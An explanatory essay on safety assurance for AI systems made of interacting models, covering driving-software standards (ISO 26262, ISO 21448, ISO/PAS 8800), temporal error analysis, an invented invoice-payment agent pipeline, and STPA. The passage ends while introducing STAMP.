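# Assuring the safety of AI systems built from many interacting models

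## Systems built from several models and how they fail

A compound AI system is a system whose behaviour comes from several models, tools and ordinary programs working together. In an autonomous car, for example, one model finds objects in the camera image, another predicts where those objects will go, and conventional code controls the steering and brakes. A team of language-model agents that handles a company's paperwork is another example. Assuring the safety of such a system means producing good reasons to believe that it will not cause unacceptable harm. This is hard for any complicated machine, and harder here because the system can cause harm even when every part works as its makers intended. Car makers have developed methods for this problem, but how well those methods suit systems based on language models is much less settled.

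*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI model as a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, and an AI system as one or more models combined with other components, such as content filters, into an application people can use. Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), in *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, write a compound system as f(L, C, D), where L is the set of language models, C the set of other components and D the design that connects them. The design matters because changing the order in which two components run may change the system's behaviour considerably, even though L and C stay the same.

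Their formula requires a language model, which would exclude most driving software. Mobileye, a company that develops self-driving technology, has a page titled *Compound AI* that uses the phrase "compound AI" for its own driving stack, which has dedicated models for sensing, planning and acting. The broader usage is better for safety because parts can combine badly whether or not any of them handles language.

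A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of the explicit rules of a conventional program. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as a language model, that developers use to build many applications. An agent is a model that pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools, in a loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds in its glossary that an agent does this with little or no human oversight.

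A language model by itself only produces output such as text, so an agent also needs a scaffold, the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and links to other models. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a common cycle in which the model writes out its next step, the scaffold turns that text into an action such as a database query, and the result goes back to the model. An orchestrator is the model or program that divides a task among other agents and collects their results. Those agents generally cannot see the whole task, so if the orchestrator divides it badly, all the later work suffers.

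### A driving stack and an invoice pipeline

A conventional automated driving system is roughly a chain of modules. The detector takes camera images and laser scans and outputs a list of objects, each with a position, a type and a confidence score. The tracker links the objects in each frame to those in the next to build a history of each object's movement. The predictor uses that history to estimate where every car and pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. The planner then picks a path, and control software turns the path into steering and braking commands. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this layout as typical, and also describes an "end-to-end" alternative in which one module maps sensor data directly to commands. An end-to-end system has fewer interfaces between parts and gives engineers fewer places to inspect its internal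 workings.

The invoice pipeline is an invented example, though Reid and colleagues list invoice processing among the uses of language-model agents. A company receives invoices by email. A reader model extracts the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the due date. An orchestrator decides whether to pay each invoice, hold it, or query it with the supplier. A payment agent pays invoices by calling a tool that sends orders to the company's bank. A checker model reviews each proposed payment against the original invoice before the order goes out.

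Messages in the driving stack are mostly numbers in fixed fields, while those in the invoice pipeline are mostly sentences, which can express nearly anything.

### How many models a real stack contains

The chain from detector to control software greatly simplifies a real car. In *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020) searched the roughly 621,000 lines of source code in Apollo 5.0, the open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, for files containing trained models. After discarding duplicates and outdated versions, they were left with 28 models for traffic lights, lanes, obstacles and trajectories.

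The figure of 18 that is also cited for this system comes from *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021), which gives it in the caption to an architecture diagram reproduced from Peng and colleagues. It appears to count the models drawn in that diagram, where one box can stand for several files, whereas 28 counts the trained model files in the code. A moving car uses fewer models than either count. For instance, Apollo 5.0 contains four camera-based obstacle detectors, and a developer picks one of them in a configuration file.

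How the models are connected matters more than how many there are. Sometimes one model's entire output is another's input. For example, the traffic-light detector draws boxes around possible lights, and a second model identifies the colour in each box. Other connections are less direct. Apollo uses its lane model's output to recalibrate the camera, then uses the new calibration to adjust the obstacle detector's results, so a mistake about lane paint can change how the system interprets a lorry. The model that predicts the path of a car in a lane uses both the car's recorded movements and lane lines from the lane model, so errors in either can affect its prediction.

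A lot of ordinary code runs between the models. Some of it discards impossible results, such as boxes with negative area. Some applies thresholds, so the software records a light as unknown if no colour scores above 0.5. Apollo's trackers, which are also ordinary code, fill gaps. For example, when the colour model cannot identify a colour, the tracker can fill in the one it held steadily a moment earlier.

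Peng and colleagues found that Baidu's automated tests covered only 21.5% of lines and 13.3% of branches (the points where a program can go one way or another). However, the system was under active development, and much of the testing effort went into the models. The version they studied is also old. *Moving Forward* (2024) describes Apollo 9.0, which has newer detectors but the same modular design.

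The same is true of some systems outside cars. *Understanding the Complexity and Its Impact on Testing in ML-Enabled Systems* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) analyzed Rasa 3.0, a system for building customer-service chatbots, and found 23 models in 15 components, with 230 instances of components interacting. Rasa's tests also covered these interactions poorly.

### Call forwarding against call waiting

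Telephone engineers ran into the underlying problem decades ago, as phone networks gained features. Kästner and colleagues cite the standard example, in which a subscriber with both call waiting and call forwarding is already on the phone when a second caller rings. Call waiting should sound a tone and keep the new caller on the line, while call forwarding should send the new caller to another number. Each feature works correctly when an engineer tests it alone, but together they conflict over how to handle the call, and neither specification defines which feature takes priority.

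An interaction failure in an AI system is harmful system behaviour that comes from how the parts combine and that nobody can trace to one part breaking its specification. Software engineers call the corresponding problem in their field the feature interaction problem.

Parts that work in series can also clash, as Kästner and colleagues show with two plugins for the blogging software WordPress. One plugin replaces the text "[:weather:]" with a weather report. The other replaces ":]" with a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the end of the weather tag, and the blog shows a broken tag ending in a smiley. Anyone who thought about this pair would have predicted the problem. But n parts can form 2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more, which for 28 parts is about 268 million. Most of those groups never interact in practice, and the 378 pairs are few enough to inspect by hand, which engineers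 often do. Checking pairs can still miss an interaction among three or four parts.

Apollo's traffic-light code could produce a failure of this kind. If a passing lorry hid the light just as it turned from green to yellow, the colour model would correctly return "unknown". The tracker would then fill in green, as its designers intended, and the planner would proceed, as it should on green. Peng and colleagues describe the tracker's rule, but the lorry is hypothetical. How much this matters depends on how long the tracker holds a colour, which looks harmless to anyone who examines the tracker alone.

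The invoice pipeline is another example. A supplier sends an invoice, gets no reply, and sends a reminder for the same goods under a new invoice number. The reader extracts both documents correctly. The orchestrator has been instructed to schedule a payment for every new invoice number, so it schedules two, and the payment agent makes both. The checker compares each payment with its corresponding document and finds that both match. The company has paid twice for the same goods, yet reviewing each of the four models separately would reveal no fault. In general, as Reid and colleagues put it, "a collection of safe agents does not imply a safe collection of agents".

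### Why learned components make it worse

In the telephone case there were at least two specifications to compare, but learned components mostly lack specifications. Kästner and colleagues contrast them with tax software, which might have one module for income, one for deductions and one for the printed form. For any input, each module's output is either right or wrong. If the return is wrong, an engineer can find the faulty module by checking each one against its specification, and repairing that module never makes correct returns less likely.

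No such document exists for a model that finds pedestrians or reads invoices, because developers train a model when they cannot write down the rule. They can say roughly what the model is for and measure how often it agrees with human labels on a set of examples, but they expect it to be wrong some of the time. Depending on the problem, they might be pleased with 30% accuracy or consider 99% only fair. An accuracy figure is an average over examples, so it does not show whether the output for a particular input is acceptable for the next part of the chain. Engineers need to know this to reason about the combined system. Correcting one model also does not guarantee a better system. In experiments on an image-captioning system, correcting one model's output sometimes made the final caption worse.

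Kästner and colleagues acknowledge that most specifications for conventional software are informal, many are incomplete, and some exist only in a programmer's head. They argue that someone could in principle supply the missing specification on demand and use it to assign blame, but that this is largely impossible for a learned component. On this account, machine learning makes an old problem worse rather than creating a new one. That seems right, and it is a reason to expect older safety methods to be useful.

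Blame quickly becomes hard to assign when several models interact. In an illustration from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units". A procurement agent trusts the forecast and places rush orders for ten times the material the factory needs. The forecasting agent made the mistake, but nobody had promised that it would read every chart correctly or told the procurement agent to doubt a forecast ten times the expected size.

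### Faults, insufficiencies and hazards

Safety engineers distinguish faults from insufficiencies. A part has a fault when it violates its specification, as when a laser scanner stops working or a currency routine multiplies where its documentation calls for division. A part has an insufficiency when it does what its makers specified, or performs about as well as they expected, but that is not good enough. The rule "pay every new invoice number" was inadequate from the start. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand has insufficient performance, even though its developers measured and accepted that rate. The car industry has a separate standard for harm from insufficiencies, ISO 21448.

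Failures of learned components are mostly insufficiencies rather than faults. If nobody can state which outputs are correct, hardly any single output can count as a breach of specification, so a wrong answer is almost always classed as an insufficiency. An engineer who looked only for faults in the invoice pipeline would examine the bank tool and the scaffold but have little to say about the four models.

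A hazard is a system state or behaviour that can lead to harm in some circumstances. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on software with learned components, gives the example of a delivery robot that goes too fast along a pavement while failing to recognise pedestrians. If the pavement is empty, nobody gets hurt. In the invoice pipeline, a hazard would be an order waiting at the bank to pay money the company does not owe. The order causes harm only if nobody cancels it in time.

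Hazard analysis is a systematic search for hazards and their causes, which engineers use to derive safety requirements. It can run forwards, from a possible mistake in one part to its consequences, or backwards, from a hazard to its possible causes. The direction can affect which causes an analyst finds. Working forwards from the reader model, an analyst would ask about misplaced decimal points and wrong account numbers. The double payment involves no reading mistake, so the analyst is more likely to find it by working backwards and asking how the company could pay money it does not owe. Neither direction is guaranteed to find everything.

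More reliable parts do not necessarily make a safer system. *Safety* uses an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and with a bigger explosion. A valve that releases excess gas protects people better, even on a tank with thinner walls. Similarly, a more accurate reader would not prevent the double payment, but a rule that holds any second payment to the same supplier for the same amount would catch it, though it would also delay some legitimate bills.

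At the end of this work, engineers usually write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They split the main claim into smaller ones until a test result or an analysis can support each one. They must also state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once every safety measure is in place, because any system of this size will have some.

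There are four main views on how to build that argument for a compound system. One traces each possible harm back to errors in individual models, as ISO 21448 encourages. Another treats safety as a problem of control and feedback, using STPA. A third puts simpler, verifiable parts around the models to limit what they can do, and a fourth relies on testing the assembled system. They differ on four questions: whether evidence about each model can be combined into evidence about the whole system, whether several models fail independently, whether a general-purpose agent has a function and a domain definite enough to analyse, and whether hazard analysis finds the failures that actually occur.

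## The case for tracing harm back to errors in each model

Car makers begin a safety analysis by asking what the vehicle could do that would hurt someone, such as failing to brake for a stationary lorry. They then work back to the errors that could cause it. For example, the planner might maintain the car's speed because the tracker lost the lorry, and the tracker might have lost it because the detector missed it in too many camera frames. By the end of the analysis, every part, including the learned ones, has a limit on how often it may make a particular kind of error.

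People who favour this approach argue that it is practical because a car contains parts from many companies. The supplier of a detector usually cannot test the whole car, but it can test the detector against a stated limit. Engineers derive that limit from the crash rate they are prepared to accept, not from the model's benchmark score.

Most of the method comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers faults, ISO 21448 covers insufficiencies, and the newer ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance on machine learning.

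### How ISO 26262 rates a hazard

ISO 26262 deals with the risk from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in cars. Engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause, then give each event three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that people may not survive). Exposure, rated from E1 to E4, measures how likely the car is to be in a situation where the malfunction matters. Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

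Together, the three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, from A (the lowest) to D. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the lookup table, in which the level depends only on the sum of the ratings. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for quality management, which means that ordinary good engineering is enough. For example, an airbag that goes off without reason is rated D, and the failure of both rear lights is rated A.

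A higher level requires developers to use stricter methods. For instance, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) show in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that level D is the only level at which the standard highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for handling software errors.

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448:2022) explains in its introduction that the older standard, ISO 26262, assumes the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the system deviate from it. ISO 26262 therefore offers little help when a detector without any fault fails to recognise a pedestrian in low sun.

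Salay and colleagues trace the gap to ISO 26262's assumption that developers can specify what each component should do. Developers refine that specification into a design and then code, and check each step against the one before. Learned components mostly lack such a specification, and a training set cannot replace one because training sets are always incomplete. Partial specifications are possible, though. For example, the researchers suggest a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, so software can discard any taller "pedestrian" as a false detection.

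Abbaspour and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm give an example of a hazard that the older rating lets through. A car has a feature that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road near a motorway, and its perception software wrongly places it on the motorway. The car offers the feature, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The engineers rated this S2, E2 and C2, which adds up to 6 and therefore QM, on the grounds that the driver is responsible for checking where the feature may be used. ISO 21448 is stricter. It requires engineers to assess the residual risk whenever severity and controllability are both above zero, however rare the situation is. The example is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that the residual risk is too high, but it shows that a QM label is not evidence that a learned component is harmless.

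### From specification to field monitoring

ISO 21448 defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies in specification or performance. ISO acknowledges that these insufficiencies could be classed as systematic faults and handled under ISO 26262, but keeps them separate because they need different countermeasures. The standard covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver not paying attention, but excludes cybersecurity threats, deliberate abuse of a feature, and functions such as airbags for which engineers already have trusted methods.

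The standard describes harm as a chain of cause and effect. A triggering condition, such as heavy rain, activates a functional insufficiency, such as a detector that performs poorly in rain. This causes hazardous behaviour by the vehicle, for example a failure to brake. If a stationary car is ahead, the failure becomes a hazardous event, and a collision follows unless somebody reacts in time.

Engineers first specify the function, the design, and the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds and weather, in which the system should work. They then identify hazards and set acceptance criteria, which state how much risk may remain when the work is done. One common criterion is that the automated function should be no riskier than a competent human driver. Abbaspour and colleagues give one undesired event per million kilometres as an example of a numerical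 target.

To find hazards, engineers often use Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), which the chemical industry developed in the 1970s. A team of experts divides the system into elements and applies a fixed list of guide words, such as "no", "less", "more", "early" and "part of", to each one. The team combines each guide word with an attribute of the element to identify a possible deviation from the design. For a car that should brake for a stationary vehicle, "no" means that it does not brake, "less" that it brakes too weakly, and "more" that it brakes so hard that the car behind runs into it. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation, and for remedies.

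The guide words are prompts for people who already understand the system, and they work less well inside a trained model. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies the technique to an underwater robot that uses a learned detector to find its dock. At the level of the whole robot, it worked much as usual. "No action" pointed to an erratic path, which could come from a sensor that sends no data, and one remedy was an acoustic guidance system. However, the analysis at this level listed misclassification by the detector as a cause without explaining it. The researchers had to add separate analyses of the model's development and its internal layers, where they found causes such as labelling mistakes. They also had to redefine some guide words, so that "less" meant too little data instead of too little water.

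After listing the hazards, SOTIF engineers look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could cause them. If the risk looks too high, they change the system. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) lists the options in the standard, which include better sensors, a better recognition algorithm, a narrower operational design domain, and handing control back to the driver. The engineers then test known scenarios, search for unknown ones, and decide whether to release the system. They continue monitoring once customers have the car, and return to the specification if they find a new problem.

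The standard sorts scenarios into four areas:

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Shrink this area by improving the system, and verify the result | Make this area as large as possible |
| **Unknown** | Find these scenarios through validation, so that engineers can deal with them | Engineers will discover many of these while looking for hazardous ones |

Unknown hazardous scenarios are difficult because nobody can list them in advance. Adee's example is Volvo's system for detecting large animals, which failed on kangaroos in Australia because of the way they move. Nothing in the system was broken, but an engineer in Sweden could easily have overlooked kangaroos when listing hazards. Data can help find what experts overlook. In a case study with lidar (laser-scanner) recordings, Adee used statistical tests to look for reasons the system missed vehicles, beyond those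 the experts had listed, and added traffic density to the model as a result.

### Where the standard is thin

A driving stack passes errors from one part to the next, and each part may absorb them or make them worse. ISO 21448 recommends several ways of analysing this, but as Adee points out, it lists scenario factors that may matter without giving concrete steps for modelling how they produce a failure. One of the methods it recommends, failure mode and effect analysis, considers failures one at a time. It also doesn't account for the timing of errors, which can be decisive for models that process a stream of images.

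In an invented example, a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary lorry and can brake at 6 m/s². Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the braking rate, which is 400 ÷ 12, or about 33 m. Its detector can recognise the lorry from 60 m away. That leaves about 27 m, or 1.33 seconds, before the car has to start braking. At 10 frames a second, the detector can miss the lorry in about 13 frames and the car will still stop in time, if we ignore delays in the brakes.

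Adding a tracker that reports an object only after five consecutive detections prevents the car from braking for a reflection that appears in a single frame. But those five frames come out of the same 1.33 seconds, so the detector can now miss only about eight frames at the start. Neither part is faulty, yet a supplier who tested the detector against a limit of 13 missed frames would approve one that could cause this car to hit the lorry.

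The order of the misses matters even more than their number. Suppose the detector misses the lorry in the fifth and tenth frames and finds it in all the others. Each miss resets the tracker's count. If the first frame arrives at exactly 60 m, the tracker reports the lorry in frame 15, when it is 32 m away, and the car hits it at about 4 m/s, even though the detector found it in 13 frames out of 15. The car would have stopped in time with a detector that missed the first eight frames and then found the lorry in the next five, although that detector would have been right in only 5 frames out of 13.

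### Adding time to the analysis

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the car-parts maker Denso have extended ISO 21448 to handle such cases. Their SOTIF Temporal Error and Failure Model, or STEAM, replaces the single error in the standard's causal chain with a sequence of errors over time. A hazardous error sequence is a particular series of errors that results from an insufficiency in one part and leads to hazardous behaviour. A hazardous error pattern describes a set of such sequences. For the invented car above, the hazardous pattern at the detector's output is "no run of five consecutive detections in the first 14 frames".

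STEAM also sorts the conditions of a scene by what they affect. Some, such as road friction, which affects how far the car slides, influence only whether bad behaviour causes harm. Others, such as the colour of an obstacle, influence only what the sensors receive. The presence of an obstacle influences both. Engineers can therefore study how dangerous a failure to brake is without modelling the camera, and consider colours and fog only when they look for the causes of that failure.

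The accompanying method, Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors (MoSAFE), has two stages. In the first, engineers build a simple model of the car's motion and driving rules, with no sensors or learned components. They then interrupt the intended behaviour and calculate what happens.

In the developers' worked example, a car travelling at 15 m/s is 117.5 m from a stationary vehicle and should stop 5 m behind it. The car normally brakes at 1 m/s² but can brake at up to 8 m/s². At each moment it calculates the braking it needs as v² ÷ (2(d − 5)), where v is its speed in m/s and d is its distance from the vehicle in metres. If something interrupts the braking, the car brakes harder afterwards and still stops in the right place, unless the braking it needs exceeds 8 m/s².

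Interruptions can come in endless combinations, so the method looks for the worst case. According to a theorem that the developers rely on, any set of interruptions can be replaced by a single one, no longer in total, that produces a harder impact. Two interruptions totalling 4 seconds led to a collision at 6 m/s in their example, and one badly timed interruption of 2.39 seconds had the same effect. This gives a table of how much lost braking could cause how much harm:

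| Total time without braking | Highest possible impact speed | Highest possible severity |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.97 s | No collision | None |
| 1.97 to 2.29 s | 5.3 m/s | S0 |
| 2.29 to 2.76 s | 7.8 m/s | S1 |
| 2.76 to 3.57 s | 10.3 m/s | S2 |
| More than 3.57 s | 15 m/s | S3 |

The approach can last up to 150 time steps of a tenth of a second each, and a collision requires at least 19 steps without braking. This pattern deliberately includes many sequences that would be harmless, which keeps it simple and errs towards safety, since it misses no dangerous ones.

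In this example, errors in size matter much less than gaps. If the car always brakes 14% less than it should, it overshoots its stopping point by less than 2.5 cm, because it keeps recalculating. Even a 50% shortfall uses up less than 2 m of the 5 m margin.

### Working backwards through the parts

In the second stage, engineers add the sensor, detector, tracker and speed measurement to the model and work backwards from the hazardous behaviour. For each part, they look for the weakest precondition, a term from the mathematics of program correctness for the largest set of inputs that leads to a given outcome. If they know the weakest precondition for "19 or more steps without braking", they know every sequence of inputs that could cause it.

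The planner fails to brake in exactly those frames in which the tracker does not report the vehicle ahead, so the pattern at its input is the same as at its output. The tracker is harder to trace back through because, in this example, it keeps reporting an object until the detector has missed it a set number of times in a row, so short runs of misses do not appear in its output. Writing down exactly which detector errors make the tracker omit the vehicle in 19 frames would be complicated. But this tracker can only remove misses, never add them, so the detector must have missed the vehicle in at least 19 frames. The probability of the hazardous behaviour can therefore be no higher than the probability that the detector misses the vehicle in 19 or more of 150 frames.

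That argument depends on the tracker's rules, so the analysis has to follow the design of the tracker in the car. The same inequality would be false for the tracker in the invented lorry example, which turned two missed frames into 14 frames without a report. An engineer who applied the inequality to a car with that tracker would get a limit that looked cautious but was unsafe.

The backward reasoning stops at the detector, because nobody can write down which images make a neural network fail 19 times. Engineers instead estimate the probability of this hazardous pattern by testing. They divide the operational design domain into sets of conditions, such as types of vehicle and weather, and measure how often the pattern occurs in each. They then multiply each rate by how often the car meets those conditions and add the results.

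This departs from ISO 21448, which requires engineers to identify triggering conditions. MoSAFE's developers argue that doing so is often infeasible and that safety does not require it. A network may miss an object because of its background or some quality of the scene that nobody can describe. They see no need to know the cause if the measured rate of hazardous patterns is low enough under each set of conditions. That seems fair as long as the test conditions resemble real driving, but it helps engineers less with the kangaroo problem, where the relevant condition was missing from the list.

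The results go into a fault tree, a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below, joined by gates that show whether one cause is enough or several must occur together. If engineers know the probabilities of the causes at the bottom, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event. ISO 21448 recommends a version called cause tree analysis. Adee notes that conventional trees treat causes as independent events that either happen or do not.

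MoSAFE keeps the tree but puts patterns over time in its boxes, so a box might contain "19 or more misses in 150 frames". A separate kind of arrow marks where the analysis replaces an exact cause with a broader one. A tree can cover several sources of error. For example, the car might brake dangerously because the tracker loses the vehicle ahead or because the car underestimates its own speed. If the two errors are rare and independent, the probability of dangerous braking is roughly the sum of their probabilities.

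In the safety case, the argument runs the other way, from a limit on crashes to a limit on errors. For each driving situation, the rate of crashes is

P(crash given pattern and situation) × P(pattern given situation) × P(situation).

The first factor is hard to measure, so the developers set it to 1, which assumes that every hazardous pattern ends in a crash. The last factor comes from field data. This leaves only the middle factor unknown, and dividing it among the parts gives each supplier a numerical target. The safety case also reserves part of the total for situations the engineers have overlooked.

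### The test on real driving software

The developers checked their analysis on WISE-ADS, a working driving system with a neural-network detector that processes lidar scans. They ran it in a detailed simulator that reproduces the dynamics of a 2015 Lincoln MKZ. After they adjusted the model's parameters to match the car, including its reaction times, the model predicted that the car could tolerate seven missed frames plus nine more that the tracker would cover, or 16 in total.

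To test this, they blocked the detector's output for between 23 and 27 consecutive frames at the most dangerous moment and ran each case 100 times. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, crashed in 17% of runs with 24, and crashed every time with 27. The prediction of 16 was therefore on the safe side, mainly because in the model, the car accelerated as hard as it could whenever it stopped detecting the obstacle, which the real software did not do. All 500 runs took seven and a half hours on one desktop computer. Trying random sequences of errors, without the model to narrow the search, would probably have taken orders of magnitude longer.

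The result supports the method, but the chosen threshold may be too lenient. The developers' final requirement limits the probability of missing 24 or more frames out of 56. That figure comes from the simulator, whereas the model guarantees safety only up to 16 missed frames. Zero collisions in 100 runs is still compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%, so only a fairly small experiment would support the safety of a detector that often missed 23 frames. A cautious engineer might prefer the limit of 16, although it demands more of the detector.

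They also tested only one kind of error in one scenario this thoroughly, although they applied the modelling to four kinds of hazardous behaviour and six scenarios. All of these involved speeding up, slowing down or giving way. They left steering errors for future work.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

Once a limit is set on a detector's errors, someone has to build a detector that meets it. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers that step for safety-related systems in production vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which has less standing than a full international standard. It concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

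*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example published by the British standards body BSI, follows a traffic-sign detector from its requirements to its tests. Richard Hawkins, a safety researcher at the University of York, starts with the number of stop signs that the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Taking into account speed, braking and the number of frames available for each sign, he derives the requirement that the detector find stop signs in the correct place in 95% of frames in which one exists within 80 m. Other requirements limit false detections to about 1% of frames and position errors to 1.2 m.

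Developers cannot train a model directly on these requirements, so Hawkins translates them into mean average precision, a standard measure of detector performance. The score must stay at or above 0.90 across a range of rain, fog, glare, darkness, and damaged or partly hidden signs. It combines missed signs, false alarms and badly placed boxes, so a detector can offset more misses with fewer false alarms. Hawkins therefore requires developers to justify the claim that meeting the threshold satisfies all three original requirements.

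The largest addition in ISO/PAS 8800 concerns data. ISO 26262 has detailed rules for code, but a model's behaviour depends heavily on its training examples, so ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to specify, check and maintain those examples much as they would a safety-critical part. In the worked example, the images must resemble those from the car's own camera, show signs that exist on UK roads, have boxes around the whole of each sign, include equal numbers of each type of sign, and cover every workable combination of conditions. The available set of about 52,000 images came from Germany, so the developers remove signs that the UK does not use. They also merge rare wildlife warnings into one class, discard surplus speed-limit signs, and generate artificial images to make up for the shortage of images showing heavy rain.

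People who did not build the model then prepare a separate set of images for the final tests, with extra examples of difficult conditions such as fog combined with low light. The chosen model kept its score above 0.90 until artificial haze reached 0.5 on the test's scale. If that is not enough, the developers can improve the model or ask the vehicle's designers to limit how much fog the car may drive in.

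The example clearly shows how to document a component, but its central requirement has the weakness that STEAM was designed to fix. Requiring detection in 95% of frames doesn't limit how the misses are grouped. If each sign appears in the same number of frames, a detector that misses 50 of 1,000 signs in every frame and finds the other 950 in every frame meets the requirement, though the car may drive straight through 50 junctions. A detector that misses each sign in one frame out of 20 has the same score but would probably cause no trouble. Hawkins mentions that the system's architect can specify how many frames of detection each sign needs. That number belongs in the detector's requirement too.

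ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 are both in their first editions and due to change. Work on a second edition of ISO 21448 began on 14 October 2025, according to *Road vehicles*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN. ISO started studying a working draft on 3 July 2026, so the 2022 text will remain in force for some time. On 10 February 2026, ISO moved ISO/PAS 8800 to stage 90.92, which means the document needs revision. ISO 26262 is also being revised.

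### Systems without clear interfaces

Tracing harm backwards requires a model of how the parts connect and a definition of an error at each connection. Driving software only partly meets these conditions. A detector's output can be checked against the facts, since a lorry is either there or not. A predictor's output can't be checked this way at the time, because the driver whose movements it predicts has not yet decided whether to turn. STEAM counts it as an error when a predictor omits a likely future, and judges a planner by how far it departs from a desired policy. Both definitions are usable, but somebody has to choose which futures count as likely and which policy is desired.

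The difficulty is greater in end-to-end designs. Salay and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that these have no separate components to analyse. Engineers might find something like a lane detector inside the network, but retraining the network on slightly different data could rearrange its whole structure. Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs. Newer systems often look more modular because they link several networks and train them together. But people cannot interpret the long lists of numbers the networks exchange, so there is still no way to define an error between them. MoSAFE's developers accept that their backward reasoning does not apply to such systems.

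Advocates of this approach use conservative approximation for systems that are merely complicated. Engineers need only a set of errors that certainly includes all those that lead to harm, even if it also includes harmless ones. The worked example treats every hazardous pattern as a crash, assumes the strongest possible acceleration, and counts harmless sequences of misses as dangerous. Each step makes the requirement on the detector stricter than necessary, which a car maker can usually accept. The resulting limit was 16 missed frames, although 23 caused no collision in the simulator.

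However, an approximation must still rest on some fact about the part. For the tracker, that fact was that it cannot create misses, which an engineer can confirm by reading the code. In the invoice pipeline, if the orchestrator is ordinary code that pays every new invoice number once, an engineer can work back through that rule to find the inputs that produce two payments for the same goods.

If the orchestrator is a language model, there is no rule to work back through. Its inputs are sentences, and a slight change of wording might alter what it does. The only approximation certain to be safe is that any input could lead to any payment, which puts no useful limit on the reader's errors. An engineer could still treat the reader and the orchestrator as one component and measure how often they propose a wrong payment, as MoSAFE measures the detector. That would give a figure for the two together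 under the tested conditions, but no separate requirement that the reader's supplier could meet.

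## The case for analysing safety as a control problem

Engineers can use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) without knowing the rule by which each part of a system turns inputs into outputs. They first ask which commands would be dangerous, and in what circumstances, and only then look for reasons why a part might give those commands. For example, an accounts department can easily say when a payment would be wrong, even though nobody can list the sentences that would make a language-model orchestrator order one.

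Nancy Leveson, who developed the method, argues that accidents in complex systems come from inadequate control over how the parts interact, so a list of component failures will miss many accidents.

### Accidents without a broken part

Traditional hazard analysis divides a system into parts, works out how each could fail, and combines the results. Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue in the *STPA Handbook* that this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, have no feedback loops between them, and interact in ways that can be examined in pairs. Older electromechanical systems came close enough to meeting these conditions, but software-heavy systems often don't.

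One of their examples is Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. The lander had to shut down its descent engines as soon as it touched the ground, which its software detected through sensors in the legs. The sensors also gave false signals while the legs were unfolding. This was normal, but the software requirements did not mention it. The programmers had decided to start the landing software early, to spread the processor's work more evenly. The software treated the signals from the unfolding legs as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

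In another example, a car-rental company in Washington state fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Cars parked on a ferry move with their engines off, so the rental cars could not drive off when they reached port. Although neither the device nor the ferries had malfunctioned, the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived.

Advocates of STPA chose these examples with the benefit of hindsight. A careful engineer could have included "false touchdown signal" in an ordinary list of sensor failures. The examples show only that such lists can miss interactions.

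### Accidents as failures of control

Leveson's alternative is the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP), a theory of how accidents happen. STPA is a method of analysis based on it. In STAMP, a controller keeps a process within certain constraints by sending it commands, called control actions, and receiving feedback about the results. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft a minimum distance apart, which the airlines would struggle to do if each chose its own routes and landing times. An accident happens when control fails to enforce a constraint. A broken part can cause this, so STAMP still covers the failures in the traditional lists.

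Controllers usually form a hierarchy. A regulator constrains an airline, the airline constrains its pilots, and the pilots supervise the autopilot. The same diagram can include people, software and organisations, which makes the approach attractive for systems that mix language models with human staff.

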